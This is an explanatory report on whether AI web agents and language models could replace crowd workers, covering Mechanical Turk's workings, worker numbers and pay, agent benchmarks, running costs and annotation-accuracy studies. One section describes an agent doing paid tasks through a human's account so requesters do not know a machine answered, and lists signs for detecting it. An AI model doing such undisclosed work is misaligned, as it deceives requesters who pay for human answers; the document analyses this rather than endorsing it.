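# Will AI web agents displace crowd workers? The evidence on AI substitution for crowdsourced labour

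## Who are crowd workers, and how could AI take their place?

Crowd workers are people who do paid tasks they find through an online platform, usually without an employment contract. Some label photographs or transcribe recordings for a few cents an item. Others answer surveys for academics, moderate posts, design logos or write code.

Amazon Mechanical Turk began as a way to find duplicate product pages on Amazon's site. Around 2000, the site had tens of thousands of them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*. Amazon's engineers could not write software to find them all, though a person could easily spot one. Venky Harinarayan, a manager, patented a scheme in which a computer split the job into small pieces and sent them to people over the internet. Amazon opened the scheme to other businesses as Mechanical Turk in 2005. Crowd workers on the platform later labelled data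 that AI systems used to learn similar tasks.

Whether those systems will now take the work depends on what AI can do, what buyers have stopped paying people for, and what has happened to the workers. People often treat evidence on one of these points as evidence on the others.

### From a posted task to a payment

Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026, shows how a microtask platform works. A retailer that wanted to sort 10,000 product photographs into categories would be the requester, the party that posts tasks and pays for them. It would first split the job into microtasks, each a self-contained job that a worker could finish in a web browser. In Amazon's example, 10,000 images became 10,000 microtasks. The retailer would then write instructions, set a reward and a time limit, and choose how many workers should do each image, since comparing several answers can help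 expose mistakes. Amazon's *How It Works* explains that a requester could also admit only workers who had passed a short test, lived in a certain place or had a good record on earlier tasks. The requester paid in advance.

If the retailer offered five cents per assignment (one worker's attempt at one task) and wanted three workers per image, the rewards would total $1,500. Amazon's *Pricing* put the platform's fee at 20% of the reward, which would add $300. The fee rose to 40% for tasks with ten or more assignments. The minimum fee was one cent per assignment, which equalled the worker's pay on a one-cent task.

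Workers saw a list of available tasks with the reward and the time allowed, and could often preview a task before accepting it. Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip a task if the pay looked too low for the effort. Workers who accepted a task kept the assignment until they submitted an answer, returned it or ran out of time. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject a submitted answer, after which the platform approved it automatically. Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) applied this rule even to the last tasks before the closure. Workers were paid only for approved answers, and a rejection also damaged their record, which could shut them out of later tasks.

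Workers had little protection if a requester rejected good work. Silberman and Irani point out in *Operating an employer reputation system* that, to join, workers had to agree that they were independent contractors with no right to a minimum wage. They appeared to requesters as numbers, without names. A requester judged the answer and the account's record, but could not directly see who, or what, had produced it.

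### Microtasks, freelance projects and managed data work

*Working without Borders*, a World Bank study (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes microtasks, such as sorting photographs, from online freelancing. Microtasks take seconds or minutes and often need only basic reading and number skills. Freelance projects, such as a website or a marketing campaign, take longer and usually call for more training. On freelance platforms such as Upwork or Fiverr, the client hires a particular person for a whole project or by the hour.

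In managed data work, an AI developer buys finished data from a vendor, and the vendor finds, tests and pays the people who make it. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) describes how this works at Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. People sign up on Scale's platform, Outlier, and Scale matches them to its customers' tasks, then collects and sells the results. The tasks include labelling objects in video, transcribing speech and comparing alternative answers from a chatbot so that developers can train it to give better ones.

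Many of these workers fit the label "crowd worker" only loosely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that about four in five were employed by a vendor or a staffing firm. Crowd work also overlaps with vendor and freelance work elsewhere. Workers enter Microsoft's microtask system, UHRS, through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Egyptian data workers and found that UHRS was the platform they had used most, and that the freelance site Upwork was also popular with them.

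The distinction still matters because each kind of work produces different evidence. A microtask has a fixed question and a recorded answer, so researchers can give the same item to a model and compare the answers. Freelance platforms display job posts and prices, which researchers can use for before-and-after studies of demand. Managed data work is covered by non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders depend heavily on surveys and on what vendors choose to release. We can learn little about whether clients still hire web developers from how well a model sorts photographs, even if it does so perfectly.

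### How many people do this work

Nobody knows the number of crowd workers to within a factor of two, or even ten, because labour-force surveys mostly miss online work and platforms rarely publish how many of their registered workers are active. Datta and colleagues estimated 154 million registered workers worldwide from web traffic and platform records, after adjusting for people with several accounts. Their second estimate, based on an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries and an older figure for North America, was 435 million. Both totals include freelancers as well as microtask workers.

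There is more reason to doubt the higher number. It includes anyone who had done any short online job through a website or app in the previous 12 months, and it was scaled up to whole regions from 956 complete responses from such workers. When Datta and colleagues checked their method against Vietnam's official labour-force survey, their figures were fairly close for people who earned their main income from online work, but more than four times too high once they added occasional workers. The lower number is an underestimate, because the traffic data barely cover China.

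The number of registered workers is also a poor guide to how many people do the work. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How many online workers are there in the world?*, counted 163 million registered profiles, but only about 14 million had ever obtained a job through the platform, and 3.3 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. Datta and colleagues gave a much higher number of active workers, 52 million in one passage and 60 million in another. They had to infer activity from website visits, assuming that about three in four visitors were workers and the rest clients. For 180 of 503 platforms, their formula implied that over 80% of registered workers were active, which seems implausible for any platform with open sign-up. The low tens of millions looks like a safer guess for how many people have a real stake in this work than the hundreds of millions in the headlines.

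Counts for single markets are no more certain. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 Mechanical Turk workers, but according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, that figure came from product documentation and was not a recent count. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, estimated that roughly 100,000 Americans did tasks there each year. For managed data work, Oxford Economics combined Scale AI's data with its own estimate of the market's size, and estimated that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned something from annotation in 2024. AWU-CWA and TechEquity thought that the makers of the largest models relied on "likely tens of thousands" of data workers, but said the number could not be determined from public data.

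### What they earn

The most detailed wage data come from Hara, Adams and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. Between 2014 and 2017 they used a browser plugin to log 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers who had chosen to install it. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more work. Workers also lost time searching for tasks and working on ones that were rejected or never submitted.

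Moss and colleagues found a much higher mean of $6.85 an hour at the end of 2019. They were all affiliated with CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk, and their data came from studies run through it. Hara and colleagues also calculated a mean hourly wage per task, timed from acceptance to submission, and got $5.66. Moss and colleagues, who timed tasks in much the same way, got $5.48 for late 2015. Much of the gap between "$2" and "$7" therefore comes from averaging over tasks instead of using the typical worker's wage, and from the four years between late 2015 and the end of 2019.

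Newer figures come from other groups of workers, so they cannot show a trend. Raymond and colleagues found that data workers in Egypt averaged $1.22 an hour and about $59 a month from platforms. They compared this with the average of $4.43 an hour that the International Labour Organization found in 2018, but that survey covered 75 countries, so the lower Egyptian average does not show that pay has fallen. The hourly figure was slightly above Egypt's average wage, but monthly earnings were well under half the minimum wage because people averaged only about 12 hours a week on the platforms.

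A US survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found median pay of $15 an hour for managed data work. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and most were not paid when no tasks were available. The survey went out through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances.

Workers' dependence on this income varies as widely as their pay, so losing tasks could hurt some much more than others. More than half of the American Mechanical Turk workers whom Moss and colleagues surveyed in 2019 called the work paid leisure, and one in five used the earnings for essential expenses. In Egypt, three in four workers needed platform income to pay their bills.

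### How a web agent works

A web agent is an AI system that uses websites through the same pages people use. Software gives a language model a goal and the current page, either as a screenshot or as the page's text with a list of its buttons and fields. The model chooses one action, such as clicking a button, typing in a box or picking from a menu, and the software carries it out in a browser. The model then receives the updated page, and the process repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on steps.

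To categorize one of the retailer's photographs, an agent would read the instructions, accept the task, look at the picture, select "footwear" and press the submit button. Each step is easy, but the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets 98% of its actions right and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 20-step task only about two times in three.

The retailer itself does not need this clicking, because it already has the photographs and can use a short program to send them to a model and save the labels in a file. A web agent is useful only where the work has to be done through a web page built for people.

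### Four routes to displacement

AI could take work from crowd workers by four routes, and only one of them needs a web agent.

The simplest route is bypass, in which the requester sends the task to a model instead of posting it. Workers see only that there is less to do. A partial version already exists in the annotation industry, where some vendors combine software with human annotators to save time, according to Oxford Economics.

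On the agent route, the requester still posts and pays for the task, but a web agent does the work through a worker's account. The requester doesn't know that AI has replaced a person, and whoever controls the account receives the reward. Such automation may predate today's AI. Hara and colleagues found tasks that took abnormally little time and suspected that automated scripts had done some of them. However, such scripts typically work on only one page layout, while an agent can attempt unfamiliar pages.

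An AI agent working through a crowd worker's account makes money mainly when the requester wants human answers or has not yet noticed that a model's answers would be good enough. A requester who is content with a machine's answers can buy them directly and avoid the platform's fee. Surveys are the obvious target, because their purpose is to collect answers from people.

On the assisted-worker route, a person stays in charge but hands much of the task to AI, and so does work that used to occupy several people. Platform rules limit how far this can reduce the number of workers. If the retailer wants answers from three different workers for each photograph, one fast worker can supply only one of them. Faster work also doesn't always mean fewer workers, since requesters might post more tasks once answers come sooner or cost less.

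The data route differs from the others because neither people nor machines do the old task any more. A company that once needed thousands of labelled photos of shoes to train an image classifier may need none if a general-purpose model already recognises shoes. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is generated by a model. In December 2025, Oxford Economics called the gains from synthetic data and automated labelling "questionable", but Scale AI, which sells human annotation, commissioned that work.

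### What evidence would reveal each route

Posted tasks should fall if requesters bypass crowd workers by using AI directly, but a fall is weak evidence on its own because requesters may have moved to another platform or vendor. The evidence is much stronger if postings fall most for the tasks that models do well, while the same requesters keep producing as many labelled items as before. Requesters' spending records would settle the question. Their public claims of automation are not enough, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity list supposedly automated services, including checkout-free shops, that relied on remote workers.

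The agent route would leave postings and payments unchanged, so evidence must come from the submissions and the accounts. Useful signs include answers given faster than a person could manage, mouse movements unlike a person's, replies to instructions that only software would read, and many accounts run from one machine. Ordinary platform data may not include these signs. For example, Hara and colleagues left keystrokes and mouse movements out of their logs to protect workers' privacy. AI-written text in an answer is weaker evidence, because a person may have pasted it in.

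If AI-assisted workers are displacing the rest, the number of tasks should hold steady while fewer people do them, each finishing more per hour. The change in how work is distributed matters more than how uneven it is at any one time, because it was uneven long before chatbots. In the 2014–2017 data, one worker completed 107,432 tasks, while half completed fewer than 130.

Evidence for the data route would come from AI developers' budgets and training methods. Developers would spend less on a type of human data with no matching rise in machine labelling of the same items, and new models would reach the same quality without that data. A drop on one platform cannot show this, nor can a drop in one type of data, because a developer that stops buying photo labels may spend the money on physicians' corrections to medical answers instead.

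## How well do web agents do tasks written for crowd workers?

An AI agent can earn money through a crowd worker's account only if requesters approve the answers. Researchers tested language models on crowd workers' instructions well before useful web agents existed. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the guidelines that workers had followed to create three well-known language datasets. For one dataset, workers had read a photo caption and written one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. For the other two, they had written questions about a Wikipedia paragraph or a news story.

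GPT-2 almost never produced an acceptable answer. Ten college graduates judged 500 outputs per task and accepted 0.4% for captions, 0.2% for Wikipedia and 4.2% for news, even though the rules allowed extra text after a valid answer. Often the model just continued the caption or the instructions. The news guidelines ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one of these. Efrat and Levy had also rewritten the forms as plain text, so GPT-2 did not have to operate a web page.

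### Mechanical Turk pages as a test

Xu, Kordi and colleagues (2024) built *TUR[K]INGBENCH*, or TurkingBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems) that keeps 158 Mechanical Turk tasks in their web pages. The tasks include paraphrasing sentences, judging sentiment, checking facts, rating dialogue and matching statements to images. The average page has 15.6 fields to fill in and is 16,800 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). Much of that is HTML, the code that lays out a web page. The same page can hold different sentences or photos, which gives more than 30,000 versions in all.

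Xu and colleagues took most of the tasks from their own and their collaborators' earlier projects. They considered adding pages from Amazon's testing area for requesters, but decided against it because the pages would have needed extra labelling and cleaning. The benchmark therefore represents what language researchers asked crowd workers to do better than it probably represents what businesses asked for.

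Xu and colleagues loaded the pages into Turkle, an open-source imitation of Mechanical Turk, and connected the model to a real browser. The model had a small library of actions. Some used the page's code to change the text in a box, tick a checkbox, choose a radio button (one option from a list), pick from a drop-down menu or set a slider. A model with vision could instead take a screenshot, click at a point on it and type. Other actions scrolled the page or fetched its HTML. The model handled one field at a time, and the software then compared each entry with the answers crowd workers had given when the task was live.

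### Scoring one page by hand

The scoring rule depends on the type of field. For a radio button or a drop-down menu, the model gets full credit if it matches the workers' majority choice and none otherwise. For checkboxes, the score is the number of boxes that both the model and the workers ticked, divided by the number that either ticked. For a slider, the software averages the distance between the model's value and each worker's, then divides by the largest value a worker gave. Xu and colleagues describe only this distance, but the score must be one minus the distance, or larger errors would score higher. For free text, the score is the overlap in wording with the closest worker's answer, measured by ROUGE, a standard metric.

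Take an invented page with a photo of a red running shoe and four questions, which three workers have already answered.

| Field | Workers' answers | Agent's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category (radio button) | footwear; footwear; sports gear | footwear | 1.00 |
| Colours (checkboxes) | red, white and black | red and white | 0.67 |
| Wear from 0 to 10 (slider) | 2; 4; 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Short description (text box) | red running shoe; running shoe; sports shoe | red sneaker | 0.40 |

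The slider answer is off by 2, 0 and 1, which averages 1. Dividing by 5 gives a distance of 0.2. For the description, the closest worker's answer to the agent's "red sneaker" is "red running shoe". The two answers share one word, which is half of the agent's words and a third of the worker's. The simplest version of ROUGE combines these fractions into a score of 0.4.

The four scores average 72%, or 87% with full credit for "red sneaker", which most requesters would accept. Requesters approve or reject the whole assignment, but the benchmark gives partial credit for each field, so neither number is the chance of getting paid. A model could score 72% overall with mistakes on almost every page.

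### What the 2024 models scored

An agent that did nothing scored 7.8%, because a few fields were correct if left alone. For example, one task asks for corrections to sentences, some of which have no mistakes. The best result was 41.7%, from a version of GPT-4 with vision that received the whole page and seven worked examples. Without vision, GPT-4 scored 39.3%, so vision hardly helped. The amount of the page the model received mattered far more, as the text-only version scored 21.3% when given only the lines of code around each field. The best open model, Qwen2, scored 34.1%. Xu and colleagues revised the paper in 2025 but tested no model from after 2024.

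The results also include a score of 100% from a program called the oracle, which enters the workers' stored answers on the page. Getting it to 100% took the lead student several months, but it showed that correct answers could be entered through the browser and scored as correct. The score doesn't measure human performance, because a new worker would sometimes disagree with the earlier majority and would often choose different words, and would lose credit in both cases. Xu and colleagues give no score for people doing the pages afresh, so we can't tell how far 41.7% is from what a competent worker would score.

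One author checked some of the scoring by hand, going through a page of GPT-4o's answers from each of the 16 test tasks, and agreed with 80 of the 134 answers that the software could read, or 60%. In one gap-filling task, the model wrote "previous" where the workers had written "this", "last" or "filled", and the software marked it wrong even though it made sense. The software also made the opposite mistake, accepting a judgement about an image that the author rejected.

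The 60% and the 41.7% are not directly comparable because one counts acceptable answers and the other averages partial credit. The sample of 16 pages is also small. Still, the automatic score was probably too harsh on free text. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites evidence of a wider problem in web benchmarks, where rule-based scoring often marks correct work as failed.

Other choices made the test easier than real crowd work. Xu and colleagues told the models the names of the fields to fill in, and no task required moving from one page to another. They also didn't test any model on the 17 hardest tasks, which needed more complicated actions than their software supported. On the other hand, they used general-purpose models and expected systems built for web pages to do better.

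### "Still far from fully automating"

Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an ethics statement that work like theirs could lead to technology that replaces crowd workers. They answer that the best models were "still far from fully automating crowdsourcing tasks", even with simplified scoring. They hope people will use such systems to help crowd workers work better and faster.

This accurately describes the models tested. If a benchmark author rejected two answers in five, few requesters would have paid for the work.

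It is much weaker as reassurance that workers won't be displaced. Displacement doesn't require full automation, because a requester who stops posting one type of task displaces the people who did it, whatever happens to the other types. The models' results already varied widely by type of input. In one run with vision, GPT-4 scored 30.3% overall, but 73.3% on checkboxes and 16.4% on short text boxes. Making workers faster can also displace some of them. The larger problem is that the answer depended on the models of 2024.

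### Web and computer-use agents since then

No one appears to have published a rerun of TurkingBench on a model from 2025 or 2026. No other benchmark discussed in this section uses pages that requesters wrote for crowd workers, so any estimate of how well current agents handle such pages has to come from tests of other computer work. Scores on those tests have risen very quickly.

WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, is one of the closest tests to crowd work. An agent gets a short request, such as finding a best-selling brand, and carries it out on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. According to *AgentBay* (2025), the best score rose from 14% to about 60% in two years, compared with 78% for people. The human score is low partly because many of the tasks, as *WebATLAS* (2025) notes, cannot be done. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a later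 version, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers. For this version, the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company that builds computer-use agents, lists 73.9% for its own largest model, 71.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 71.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores are not directly comparable with the 78% for people, which comes from the uncorrected tasks.

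The model completed 73.9% of all tasks, including 76.3% of those that stayed on one website but only 17 of the 48 that involved several. The single-site figure is more relevant to crowd work because most microtasks take place on a single page. Successful attempts took a median of ten decisions, which is also closer to a microtask than to a day's office work.

Agents now score above the human baseline on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) reports that when OSWorld came out in 2024, people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a company's copy of the official results, covers a corrected version of the tasks. On that version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% that October, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%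 in August 2026. The top entry, an agent that could also write code, scored 90.2%. The human score comes from the original version, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain a lead of 14 to 18 points.

Scores fall again on newer tests. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 new tasks for 20 web applications, including 79 that depend on audio or video. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The best two agents, built on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and run through their makers' own coding tools, passed 62.3%. The best result with a generic set-up was 30.3%. The models were different too, but the software around a model seems to matter a great deal.

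These benchmarks run on copies of websites, which never change. Online-Mind2Web uses live sites, and a comparison in *BrowserForge* (2026) lists success rates of 78.7% for the Navigator agent and 69.0% for Google's computer-use model. The scoring is less certain, because another model usually judges whether the agent succeeded. *WebRetriever* (2026) found that the most common automatic judge for this benchmark matched human judgments about 85% to 87% of the time, so gaps of a few points between agents mean little. Averages can also hide large differences between sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) tested OpenAI's older Operator agent on live sites and found that it completed 68.6% of tasks overall, but 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking.com.

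The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take an average of more than 250 steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit but fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks, and Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a partial-credit score of 89.3% on a later edition of the benchmark. The gap between partial and full completion matters more for long freelance jobs, which the Remote Labor Index tests more directly, than for labelling a photograph.

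### What carries over to crowd workers' pages

A TurkingBench page demands two separate abilities. The agent has to operate the page, and it has to give a good answer.

Progress on operating web pages almost certainly carries over to crowd work. Finding and clicking the right box is much the same in a labelling task as in a shop's order form, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists filling out online forms among the tedious jobs the model can take over. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate small controls in crowded professional software, the largest NorthCUA model reached 93.3%. Long pages should no longer be much of an obstacle either. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test that involves picking out one of eight similar passages in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text, many times the length of an average TurkingBench page.

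Scores like these vary somewhat because developers choose their own settings. OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, while the *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives 80.0%. Either level of accuracy would be ample for a form with large radio buttons.

The second ability is harder to infer. In WebArena or OSWorld, the request usually has a definite result that software can check, such as a changed setting or a saved file. Crowd tasks often require a judgement, such as how strongly one sentence implies another or whether a reply in a dialogue is good. An agent can operate the page without error and still select the wrong answer. Selecting the right one depends on how well models label data, whether or not a web page is involved.

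Even so, a model from late 2026 would very probably beat 41.7% on TurkingBench by a wide margin. It could still score well below 100%, because some sensible answers would lose points for using words that no worker used. A reliable rerun would need new scores from people on the same pages and a check for memorised answers, since Xu and colleagues put the benchmark's data online and newer models may have trained on it.

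### Finding tasks and keeping an account

Benchmarks supply the task. Xu and colleagues, for example, gave each model the address of the page and the names of the fields. Crowd workers have to find their tasks first, and workers on Mechanical Turk lost a good deal of time searching. An agent could search the task list without getting bored, but it would also have to judge which tasks pay enough and which requesters reject good work. None of the benchmarks above tests whether agents can find and choose tasks.

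The worker then has to qualify. A capable agent might well pass a requester's short test, since it is just another page of questions, but capability alone won't give it the required location or approval record. An approval record takes time to build. If an agent got 90% of its assignments right and requesters rejected every wrong one, its approval rate would settle at 90%, too low for tasks that require 95%. In practice, requesters miss errors, so a mediocre agent could keep qualifying for longer than its accuracy suggests.

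Workers can also protect their record by returning tasks they can't do properly, such as one where a photo fails to load. Agents have been bad at this. Pillai and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which computer-use agents carried on in 60% to 90% of cases where the instructions were ambiguous, unsafe or impossible. The largest NorthCUA model still has some of this weakness. It found 91.7% of the controls that were on the screen, but when the control was missing, it correctly declined only 75.9% of the time.

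Account management is the most explicit omission from benchmark tests. Kerboua and colleagues start each task in a browser that is already logged in. The NorthCUA developers excluded eight OSWorld tasks because those tasks required setting up a Google Drive account. On a crowd platform, somebody has to open the account, prove their identity, receive the money and deal with any suspension.

For now, the easiest solution is to keep a person involved. *AgentBay* describes a system that passes control to a human whenever a site requires a password or shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle for telling people from programs. Its agents failed on 36% of the CAPTCHAs, and a person needed only 15 to 20 seconds to take over and solve one. Agents will therefore probably first enter crowd work through workers who sign in, solve the occasional puzzle and leave the answers to an agent, rather than through accounts of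 their own. The benchmark scores above don't measure how common this is.

### What a page costs

Agents also have to be cheap enough to run at a profit. For an agent working through a worker's account, a task is profitable if the reward multiplied by the chance of approval is more than the cost of running the model. On a five-cent task with a 90% chance of approval, the model must cost less than 4.5 cents to run.

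Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. At those prices, reading an average TurkingBench page of 16,800 tokens once would cost about 13 cents. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens to plan and enter its answers, that would add 4 cents, for a total of about 17 cents. Anthropic doesn't count tokens exactly as Xu and colleagues did, so this rough estimate could be off by a fair amount.

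The cost depends heavily on how much text the agent reads at full price. If it reread the whole page at full price for each of 16 fields, the bill would be about $2.20. But text the model has recently read costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which lowers the total to around 22 cents. The next page in the same batch should be much cheaper, because the instructions stay the same and only the sentences or photos change. If nine-tenths of the page were unchanged, that next page would cost about 6 cents, mostly for writing the answers.

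The median Mechanical Turk worker earned $2 an hour in the mid-2010s, and at that rate 6 cents pays for a little under two minutes. A person would probably need longer than that to fill in 16 fields. So on long, repetitive pages, even one of the most expensive models looks competitive with some of the worst-paid workers, though perhaps not on a single page with long instructions and one low-paid question. Smaller models change the cost comparison further. The smallest NorthCUA model, which has 9 billion parameters and is free to download, scored 67.2% on WebArena-Verified, less than five points behind Astra. An operator who ran it on rented hardware would pay for computing time rather than for each token.

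On long tasks, failures make agents much more expensive than their price per attempt. Steel.dev, a company that collects benchmark results, lists an agent from the start-up Simular at $15.70 per OSWorld 2.0 task. These tasks take a person about 1.6 hours, so the agent costs roughly $10 per hour of human work. But it fully completed only 28% of the tasks, which raises the cost to about $56 per completed task, excluding the cost of checking which tasks were completed.

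Speed is less of a barrier than it was. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which agents took longer than people on the original OSWorld tasks. In a simulation by OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on a subset of OSWorld 2.0. That is well under the median time for people on the full set, although Astra earned only 72.6% of the credit. A slow agent can also work on many pages at once, as long as it finishes each one before the assignment's time limit.

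Most of the 17 cents for a TurkingBench page pays for reading instructions and layout that requesters designed for people. A requester who bypasses the platform also avoids most of that cost, because they can replace the page with a one-line question.

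## Do language models label data as well as crowd workers?

A requester who sends items straight to a model gets back only labels, so their quality and cost are what matter. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media sites moderate posts. Some tasks only required deciding whether a tweet was relevant, while others required choosing among six topics or 14 ways of framing an issue. Both were scored against labels from political science students who followed the same instructions, counting only texts on which two students agreed.

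ChatGPT's labels matched the students' labels more often than the workers' labels did, by about 25 percentage points on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the cost of a worker's label.

The workers were a weak standard of comparison. Two of them gave a text the same label only 56% of the time, compared with 79% for two students. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was not very accurate either. On the relevance questions, where random guessing would be right half the time, it was right 59% to 83% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label in at least 91% of cases, but consistent labels can still be wrong.

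### GPT-4 against a well-run crowd

He, Huang and colleagues (2024) objected in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* that studies like the one by Gilardi and colleagues had not used crowds properly. Gilardi and colleagues had chosen workers partly by Amazon's "Masters" label, which earlier research had found ineffective. They also hadn't removed careless workers during the task or combined several answers into one.

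He and colleagues hired 415 Mechanical Turk workers to sort 3,177 sentence fragments from 200 biomedical abstracts into categories such as background, method and finding, aiming to pay them $10 an hour. A biomedical expert supplied the reference labels. The abstracts dated from 2022 or later, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training.

GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the crowd's best result. Twenty workers labelled every fragment on each of two page designs, but their most common answer was right only 44% to 48% of the time. Reaching 81.5% required using the better page design, removing every label from workers who had ever failed a check, and applying an algorithm that weights answers by each worker's estimated reliability. The same filtering and algorithm gave 67.1% with the simpler page. A requester without the expert's labels could not have known which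 combination would work, so most requesters would probably have got less than 81.5% from this crowd.

Adding GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the workers were better at spotting findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories. But only two of the 16 combinations beat GPT-4 alone. Having one worker label an abstract once cost about 42 cents, including Amazon's fee, compared with about 6 cents for GPT-4.

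### A test for replacing annotators

An accuracy score can't settle whether to replace people. As on TurkingBench, people also lose marks when they differ from the majority, so 80% might be excellent on one task and poor on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with another person the requester could have hired. Their test has five steps:

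1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the model labels them too.
2. The requester sets one person aside. For each item, the requester counts how many of the remaining people agree with the model, and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. The requester works out the share of items on which the model did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
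4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin, written ε. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, since replacing expensive people saves more.
5. The requester repeats this for every person, with a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated testing. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

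Suppose workers A and B label a photo of a running shoe "footwear", worker C labels it "sports gear", and the model chooses "footwear". When the model and C are each compared with A and B, the model agrees with both workers and C agrees with neither, so the model does better. When the model and A are each compared with B and C, both agree only with B, so they tie.

Suppose that over 100 photos the model does better than A on 12, A does better on 8, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 92% and A's is 88%, and the model easily beats A. If the 12 and the 8 were reversed, the model would trail by four points, which is within the ten-point margin. It would still fail, because 100 photos are too few to rule out a true gap of more than ten points. Against an expert, where the margin is larger, the model would clearly win even when trailing by four points.

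The test shows whether a model can replace a particular group of annotators, not whether its labels are correct. If the annotators are careless, a mediocre model can pass, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to publish how well the annotators agreed with each other. They also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority answer. That is fine for photos of shoes but less so for hate speech, where a lone dissenting annotator may be the only one who understood the insult.

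Among 2024 models such as GPT-4o, at least one passed on nine of ten datasets. Success varied even within a dataset. On pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape.

### What newer models can replace

The original test needs the same people to label every item, but the pool of crowd workers keeps changing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. The model passes if it is clear that the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%.

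The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed. Results depended more on the task than on the model. With the standard prompt, every text model passed on judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion.

A requester who picks a strong model can probably get a higher pass rate than the overall 47%. Eleven of the 18 models tested were small open ones, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026. Google's three models passed 44 times out of 60. But on several datasets, such as those where people judged which generated image or voice was better, the people barely agreed with each other. A pass on those datasets is weak evidence that a model labels well, because replacing one noisy label with another changes almost nothing.

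*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on crowd workers. The three PhD students took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and compared their own labels with those of 13 models and 165 crowd workers, all following the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

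On the seven tasks where the students agreed with each other most, their agreement (alpha) averaged 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the students' agreement fell to 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On both sets, crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. The comparison with crowd workers used only 20 texts per task, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary work. Gilardi and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with a much weaker model and a different group of workers.

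Many apparent errors came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of rules, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. The two weakest models they singled out did worse with the longer rules.

### Other languages and minority views

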